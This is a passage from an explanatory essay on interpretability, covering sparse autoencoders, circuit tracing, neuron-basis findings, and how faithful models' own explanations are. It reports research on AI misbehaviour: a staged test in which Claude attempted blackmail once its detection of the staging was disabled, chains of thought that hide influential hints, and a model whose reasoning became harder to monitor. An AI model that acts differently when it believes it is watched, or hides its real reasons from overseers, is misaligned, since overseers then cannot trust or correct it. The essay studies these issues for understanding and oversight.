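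The penalty also distorts the results. For the photograph of a cat, the loss is (1 − h)² + λh, where h is the strength of the cat entry. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at h = 0.9, so the cat entry is slightly weaker than the cat feature in the network. The photograph of a cat and a car causes a bigger problem. The autoencoder must set two entries to 1 to rebuild its activity from the true features, which adds a penalty of 2λ. A spare entry that stood for "cat and car together" would add a penalty of only λ. If such photographs are common enough, training will favour this entry, although the network has no such feature.

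Researchers can test an entry by changing its strength and putting the altered activity back into the network. In 2024 Anthropic amplified an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model, Claude, which then brought up the bridge even in answers about unrelated subjects. The experiment showed that the entry affected what the model wrote, but not that the rest of the dictionary was accurate.

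### Tracing a circuit

To explain a decision, researchers also need to know how the features interact, so they look for circuits. Tracing a circuit usually begins with an estimate of how much each part contributed to a later one:

contribution of i to j = aᵢ · ∂zⱼ/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of the earlier part, and the derivative is how strongly the later part's input zⱼ responds to a small change in aᵢ. Suppose a language model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The program starts at the answer, "Austin", and calculates the contribution of every feature that feeds into it. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.6, it contributes 1.2. The program keeps the features that contribute most and repeats the calculation for each of them. The result is a diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" lead to "Austin".

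The diagram is only a hypothesis, partly because derivatives describe only the effects of small changes. A stronger test is to copy activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose we think part of a model stores the sum in brackets when the model works out (4 + 3) × 2 = 14. We run the model on (1 + 1) × 5, record the activity of that part, and insert it into the first calculation. If we are right, the model should now answer 4, because 2 × 2 = 4.

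Until recently, most circuit tracing used dictionary features or a related kind of replacement network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this may be unnecessary, because a description in terms of a language model's own neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features. They built a system that traces circuits through the neurons directly, so researchers don't have to train a second network or worry about what it misses.

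A traced circuit explains one output, or at best a group of similar ones. The hardness proofs from an earlier section also imply that no fast program can reliably find the smallest circuit.

### Activity that the dictionary misses

An autoencoder's reconstruction x′ never matches x exactly. Researchers can measure how much the difference matters by feeding x′ into the rest of the network in place of x and checking how much worse the network's predictions become. The missing activity might be noise, features too rare to be included in the dictionary, or computation that doesn't consist of separate features. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that Olah, who now works at Anthropic, has said it may turn out that "a large fraction of the neural network universe is effectively unobservable dark matter."

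There are also problems with the activity that the dictionary does cover. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. For example, a feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

Some of this vagueness may arise because a dictionary entry is a single direction, while some features seem to need several. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives the example of a rabbit feature in an image network that spans a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Activity recovered from a video of a walking wolf moves in step with the animal.

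For example, the network that adds by rotation places numbers around a circle, and the feature is the position on the circle. If an autoencoder describes a circle of radius 1 using one active entry at a time, its worst error is 0.71 (the sine of 45°) with four entries and 0.26 (the sine of 15°) with twelve. Adding entries reduces the error but splits one simple feature, the angle, into a long list of features that seem unrelated. A researcher who saw only the list might conclude that the computation was too complicated to understand.

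Curved features are compatible with the view that networks represent things in a simple, linear way. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, points out that the usual definition of a linear representation combined separate claims, one of which is that every feature is one-dimensional. Someone can give up that claim and still hold that a network's activity is a sum of features.

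### Dead salmons and random networks

In a well-known neuroscience experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots of apparent brain activity, which were due to chance. If a scan covers 10,000 points and one in a thousand passes the test by chance, about ten will seem to respond.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that research on networks has the same weakness. Several explanation methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible results for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The saliency maps in the previous section had this problem too. A large network has so many neurons and possible directions that searching them all will find a match for almost any concept.

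Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can get scores close to those for trained networks on the usual overall measures, such as how well a language model can explain the features they find. This may be because text already consists of many sparse features, which a random network mostly passes on. If so, an autoencoder could find a feature for Korean text in a network that does nothing with Korean. Some features in trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but a good average score doesn't show which ones.

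*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also stresses that several explanations may fit the same data. The activity (0.5, 0.87) in our example could mean "cat" plus "car", or a single feature that lies between them. Measuring it more precisely would not show which explanation is correct. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

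This weakens both sides of the argument about whether people can understand networks. Some reported successes may be illusions, and a failed dictionary is poor evidence that a network has no understandable structure, because the dictionary itself may be flawed.

### Results against simple methods

If a dictionary captures what a model uses, it should help people predict or control the model. In AxBench, a test of ways to make a language model bring up a chosen concept, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives, and no method that changed the model's internal activity did better than asking for the concept in the prompt. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to detect lies with such dictionaries also generally failed to beat simpler methods.

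These tests measure usefulness, and an accurate description may not help with a particular task. Still, the results removed one of the best reasons to believe that the dictionaries were accurate. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda, who had also led the work on modular addition, argued that researchers should stop trying to explain large models completely and pursue more limited goals that would make AI safer.

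### Cammarata's rereading

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including his own, and that they could study most neurons directly.

His first example was the neuron 4e:55. He looked again at the images that activated it for a single thing they might all show, and wrote that "almost instantly it was obvious" that the neuron responds to V shapes. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and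 cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that respond to a pose or shape shared by different objects. He also re-examined the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread out over several dog neurons. If the network had been storing the car there, later neurons should have read it back out, as in our trumpet example. He found that none did, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

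Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense, which Cammarata blames on the network's design. He retrained it with later improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. According to the superposition account, a network that runs out of neurons would instead start to represent unrelated things with the same neuron.

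For language models, he proposes that a neuron develops during training the way a branch grows, by putting out side shoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of web code and some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, both turned out to be "pr" words.

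This reading of particular neurons is persuasive, and the experiment with different sizes is a real test because the two accounts predict different results. But a person who looks at unrelated pictures for long enough will probably find a common thread, so a proposed meaning counts for more if it predicts how the neuron responds to images that nobody had looked at when they proposed it. The V-shape hypothesis does fairly well by this standard. It implies that the neuron should ignore cats and cars whose outlines don't taper, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not respond to a Dobermann's muzzle or a snail's shell.

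### What 1.7%, 70% and 90% measure

The essay attracted attention largely because of three percentages:

| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Criterion | A written explanation counted as good enough | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL is an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had a language model write an explanation of each neuron, then measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity. By the most generous measure, 1.7% of the neurons, or about 5,200, were interpretable. With newer tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The results differ because the tests measure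 different things. An explanation can correctly identify a neuron's main subject and still predict its activity poorly, and such a neuron would fail the first test and pass the second.

The 90% comes from a different network, the Chinese language model Qwen3-32B, and from a different unit. In models of this type, a neuron works out two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a function:

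activity = u · g/(1 + e^(−g))

If g is well below zero, the activity is close to zero. If g is 4 and u is 2, the activity is about 7.9, and if u is −2, it is about −7.9. A pole is apparently either the strongly positive or the strongly negative end of this range. If a neuron responds to rivers at one end and to tax law at the other, each pole responds to one topic, so the neuron would add two successes to the count, although many people would call it polysemantic.

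Of the remaining poles, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits preliminary and says the share depends on what counts as a single thing and on how weak an activation is included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He included a number because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

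*NeuronScope* (2026) illustrates the effect of such choices. The system breaks what activates a neuron into small conditions and groups similar ones. A simplified version found about five meanings per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, another language model. It might, for example, separate a neuron's response to prepositions from its response to passages about causes. Cammarata might count some of these groups as offshoots of one job, so the two results may describe similar neurons.

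### Replies to the essay

Some people at OpenAI called the essay historic, but many specialists were less enthusiastic. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work solid and important but warned that researchers had not gone from understanding 1.7% of neurons to 90% by the same measure.

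Nanda also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. This objection would apply even if the percentages were right. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Similarly, someone can know every word in a sentence and miss what it means. Cammarata answers part of this by arguing that understanding accumulates, since each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He therefore expects a whole network to be easier to understand than an isolated part. He also suggests that labelled neurons might be most of what researchers need, but calls this highly speculative.

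Goodfire sells interpretability. It has built a tool with the Japanese company Rakuten that uses sparse autoencoders to detect personal data, and investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026. It gains if customers believe that people can understand networks. But the essay argues against the need for a technique that Goodfire has sold, so it is more than an advertisement. The essay also conflicts with some of the company's research. Goodfire lists among its publications a 2025 paper by Gorton and Lewis, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The title attributes the errors caused by invisible image changes to superposition, the mechanism that Cammarata now doubts.

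### The technical paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), with Cammarata as one of its five authors. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results do not directly confirm the 90%. The researchers traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They defined the neuron's role by these circuits, which they grouped into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

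They also tested how well short written descriptions captured the neurons:

- A language model that read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values that a model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be undone.
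- A model that read the description could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The first test is easier than it sounds. The description "Colorado" is enough to pick out a passage about Colorado from random ones, but predicting the neuron's response to a passage about Utah would be harder. The other two tests are more demanding, because a wrong description would probably fail them. The 73% still leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained, and only strong activity was included.

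Tigges and colleagues justify the focus on strong activity with another experiment, in which switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But small changes in loss can matter a lot. With the exponent of 0.05 from our earlier illustration of scaling laws, a 2.9% increase would be expected from training the model with about 44% less computation. The weak activity may therefore account for much of the difference between a good model and a fairly good one.

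In a network the size of GPT-2 XL, the remaining 7.8% of neurons would still number about 24,000 for every token. Even if each had a clear label, a person would need some way to group them before they could explain a decision.

Besides neurons, a transformer language model has attention and an internal channel that carries the running total from layer to layer. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam expects that researchers will need a different tool for each, and he considers the layers of neurons already fairly tractable.

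### An outside check

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic came closest to an independent test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (23 November 2026). They studied what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it, and did not repeat Goodfire's counts. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, so its effect may be simpler than the conditions that activate it.

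One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", which is part of the tool's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the fourth Gospel's traditional author. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

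This supports Cammarata's view that many neurons look incoherent because researchers have looked at them in the wrong way, though it is a narrower claim than his. "Pushes towards John" accurately describes what the neuron does, but it doesn't explain how the model determined that both questions called for that name. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so a researcher has to change many of them to make the model get one fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still see where the answer came from.

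*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports better practical results for neurons than dictionaries had achieved. Selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods could. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Representations that can be put into words

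In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that connects patterns of activity inside Claude with words. (A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each output responds to a small change in each input.) They used it to find a small set of patterns that play a special role in the model. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* explains that the researchers compare this set to a global workspace, which in one theory of human consciousness is the central working memory that conscious thought depends on.

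Each pattern corresponds to a word or concept, whether or not Claude goes on to write it. For example, when Claude was counting silently, the pattern for "counting" was active inside the model but the word did not appear in the output. Copying and swapping patterns had the expected effects. The researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" when Claude had to say how many legs a spider has, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency.

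An earlier experiment had put Claude in a staged situation where it could blackmail a supervisor. The lens showed that the words "fake" and "fictional" became active as the model read the emails, before it had produced any output. When the researchers disabled these patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on detecting that the situation was staged.

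To learn what the workspace does, the researchers suppressed all of it. Claude could no longer draw conclusions in several steps, write summaries or compose rhymes. It could still write fluently, classify sentences and answer simple factual questions. In one test, the model continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish but identified the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

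So a lot of computation happens outside the workspace, including whatever produces correct Spanish, but humans may still be able to understand it. Most people can't state the rules of their own grammar either, but linguists have described many of them by studying what people say. Likewise, a person can describe what Cammarata's neuron for "iy" does, whether or not it is part of the workspace.

But the lens finds patterns by their connection to words. If a model used a concept for which no word exists, the lens might show a loose mixture of related words or nothing at all. The angles in the addition network would be hard to find this way if nobody knew about trigonometry. Labelling neurons has a similar weakness, because both people and language models write the labels in existing vocabulary. If a feature that nobody could name had strongest examples that happened to look alike, it would get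 a wrong label. Otherwise, it would end up among the 2% to 4% of poles that Cammarata does not yet understand.

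## The model's own account of its reasoning

A user can ask a language model for its reasons, which is impossible with an earthquake formula. Suppose a lender gives our applicant's file to a language model, which recommends refusing the loan. When the applicant asks why, the model writes that the late payment and heavy card use made the loan too risky. The applicant needs no special tools to read this explanation and can ask follow-up questions. But the explanation may only resemble what people usually write about refused loans, without describing the computation that produced this recommendation.

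Language models learn to write explanations by imitating explanations in human text. They learn a task, such as adding numbers, when training adjusts their parameters until they produce the right outputs. Ordinary training does not compare the explanation with the activity inside the network, so it does not favour a faithful explanation over one that merely sounds right.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

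Researchers at Anthropic found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features that the model used to add 36 and 59. They found two paths that work in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
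- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer, so the first path can be quite inaccurate.

The model also uses the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 in other tasks. The feature was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in the addition.

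The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. Its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The reply is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, and it is partly faithful to the model's computation, which does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. But it leaves out the estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find in the computation they traced.

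Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The model may therefore have done some carrying that the method missed. Still, the model's account was unfaithful even though people can easily follow the two paths.

### People's explanations of their own choices

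People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the one on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes what, without observing the process that produced it, so an onlooker with the same ideas would guess the same reasons. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well, since most people would guess it. Language models also learn from text in which people explain themselves, so some of the explanations they imitate were probably already unfaithful.

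### Steps written before the answer

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought is written before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it can be part of the computation. If Claude had written out the carrying before it gave the sum, the same words might have described its reasoning faithfully. Companies now train many models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls these chains "streams of synthetic text" and warns that the science is far from settled.

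A model may write out steps before its answer without using them to reach that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares two problems. One required the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step that the model had written down. The other required the cosine of a large number, and the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When the question came with a suggested answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there.

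### Hints planted in questions

Researchers can also test a chain of thought without looking inside the model. The lender could run our applicant's file twice, adding a note the second time that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model recommends approval without the note and refusal with it, the note probably changed the decision. If the chain of thought for the refusal mentions only the late payment, it has left out something important.

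In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young extended the experiment to 12 models with public parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and used another language model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the model had relied on the hint.

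| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

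The table omits the sixth hint, which put the wrong answer first in the list and rarely changed the model's choice. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases in the table. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of hints in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and may have used a different version of the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59%. It also reported that a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time in the same test. This comparison is more informative than the 59% alone, and it suggests that the training made explanations more complete, at least about hints.

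The result also depends on the judge. A second automatic method applied to Young's cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Such differences can arise when a model mentions the professor's opinion given as a hint but presents the answer as the result of its own analysis. Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), searched nearly the same responses for words such as "professor" and "expert" and found them in 97.6% of the cases with that hint. The judge in the first paper concluded that only 53.9% acknowledged relying on the professor.

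The word search also covered the final answer that a user sees. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. In an extreme example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its chain of thought in 93% of cases, but in none of its 819 answers. The search probably exaggerates the difference, because listed words such as "source" and "consistent" can easily appear in a long text for other reasons. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will miss many influences that the chain of thought reveals.

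Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which doubts whether models' explanations reflect real introspection, points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some models may have switched answers by chance and had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

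### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this argument against the hint tests. They took chains of thought that did not mention a hint and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. Where an answer changed, the text had affected it despite omitting the hint.

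They also found that a hint can influence the answer through steps that never mention it. In our example, the manager's note might lead the model to write at length about the late payment, and that text might then lead to the refusal. The chain of thought would be part of the computation, but the applicant would still not learn that the note made the difference between approval and refusal.

Their third argument is weaker. They generated many responses to each question and found that, for one model, there was nearly a 90% chance that at least one of 16 would mention the professor. They take this as a sign that single responses are often just incomplete. But if each response has a chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance for at least one of 16 is

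1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

With p = 0.13, this is already 0.89, but a user who reads one response would miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped for hints hidden in attached data or in marks beside the answers.

### When the model settles on an answer

A chain of thought can also continue after the model has in effect chosen its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by checking responses at many points along the way. They used three methods:

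1. A probe, a small network trained on the model's internal activity, predicted the final answer.
2. The researchers cut the text off and made the model answer immediately.
3. Another language model read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

On easier questions, which mainly tested recall, the first two methods could usually predict the final answer from the start, well before it was apparent from the text. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. One of these questions asked what people meant by "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

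On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began with accuracy close to that of guessing and improved as the text progressed. The researchers measured how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the text reader's, where 0 means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

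A model that keeps reasoning after it has reached an answer may be checking it, as a person might, though the word "theater" suggests a pretence. Such checks sometimes help. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for an older version. The model then wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. If the researchers had stopped the model at 90%, it would have given the wrong answer.

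In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tried to find the step that decides a model's answer. They cut off responses from three smaller models after each sentence, made the model answer at that point, and measured its confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence often settled the answer. On average this sentence came near the middle of the text, but its position varied by model. Google's Gemma 4 often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of the text, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

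To test whether the steps mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, each by at most 5.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the decisive sentence | Same answer after changes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier steps clearly affected the answer. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later ones have little or no influence, but altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, which suggests otherwise. Perhaps the later steps usually don't change the answer because they agree with the earlier ones. The study also kept only responses in which writing out the steps had greatly raised the model's confidence, so it does not show how often a model could have answered without them.

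### Predicting what the model will do next

Even an explanation that misdescribes the computation can be useful if it helps people predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models. In a typical task, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained its judgement. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

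gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped with every model but left most of the errors.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. By contrast, Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of their own reasons were often no better than an onlooker's guess. Mayne and colleagues take the result for models as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the same parameters produce both the judgements and the explanations, so a model that has learned to treat age as important may both act on age and mention it without having any access to the computation behind a particular answer.

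About 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all the predicting models. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answers to many other sums, because carrying and the method Claude actually uses both give the right result.

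### Problems that need written steps

The strongest reason to trust chains of thought applies to hard problems. A standard transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and the last layer's result can reach the first layer only as a written token. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, some of it has to be written out in the text. This would explain why the text and the probe improved together on hard questions, and why altering early numbers in the mathematics solutions changed so many answers.

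People can read these steps without mapping any neurons. In Young's experiment, a typical chain of thought was 827 to 3,818 tokens long, depending on the model, which a person can read in minutes. But a chain of thought only divides a decision into smaller ones. If the model writes that the late payment is the main concern, the text does not explain why the network produced that sentence rather than one about card use.

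Chains of thought will remain informative only if models keep needing them and the text stays readable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" (as quoted by Gizmodo) in chain-of-thought monitorability for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models.

Astra uses a looped transformer, which can send activity through the same layers several times before producing a token, so more of the calculation can happen without appearing in the text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. Researchers would then have to recover those steps from the network's internal activity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping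 chains of thought monitorable.
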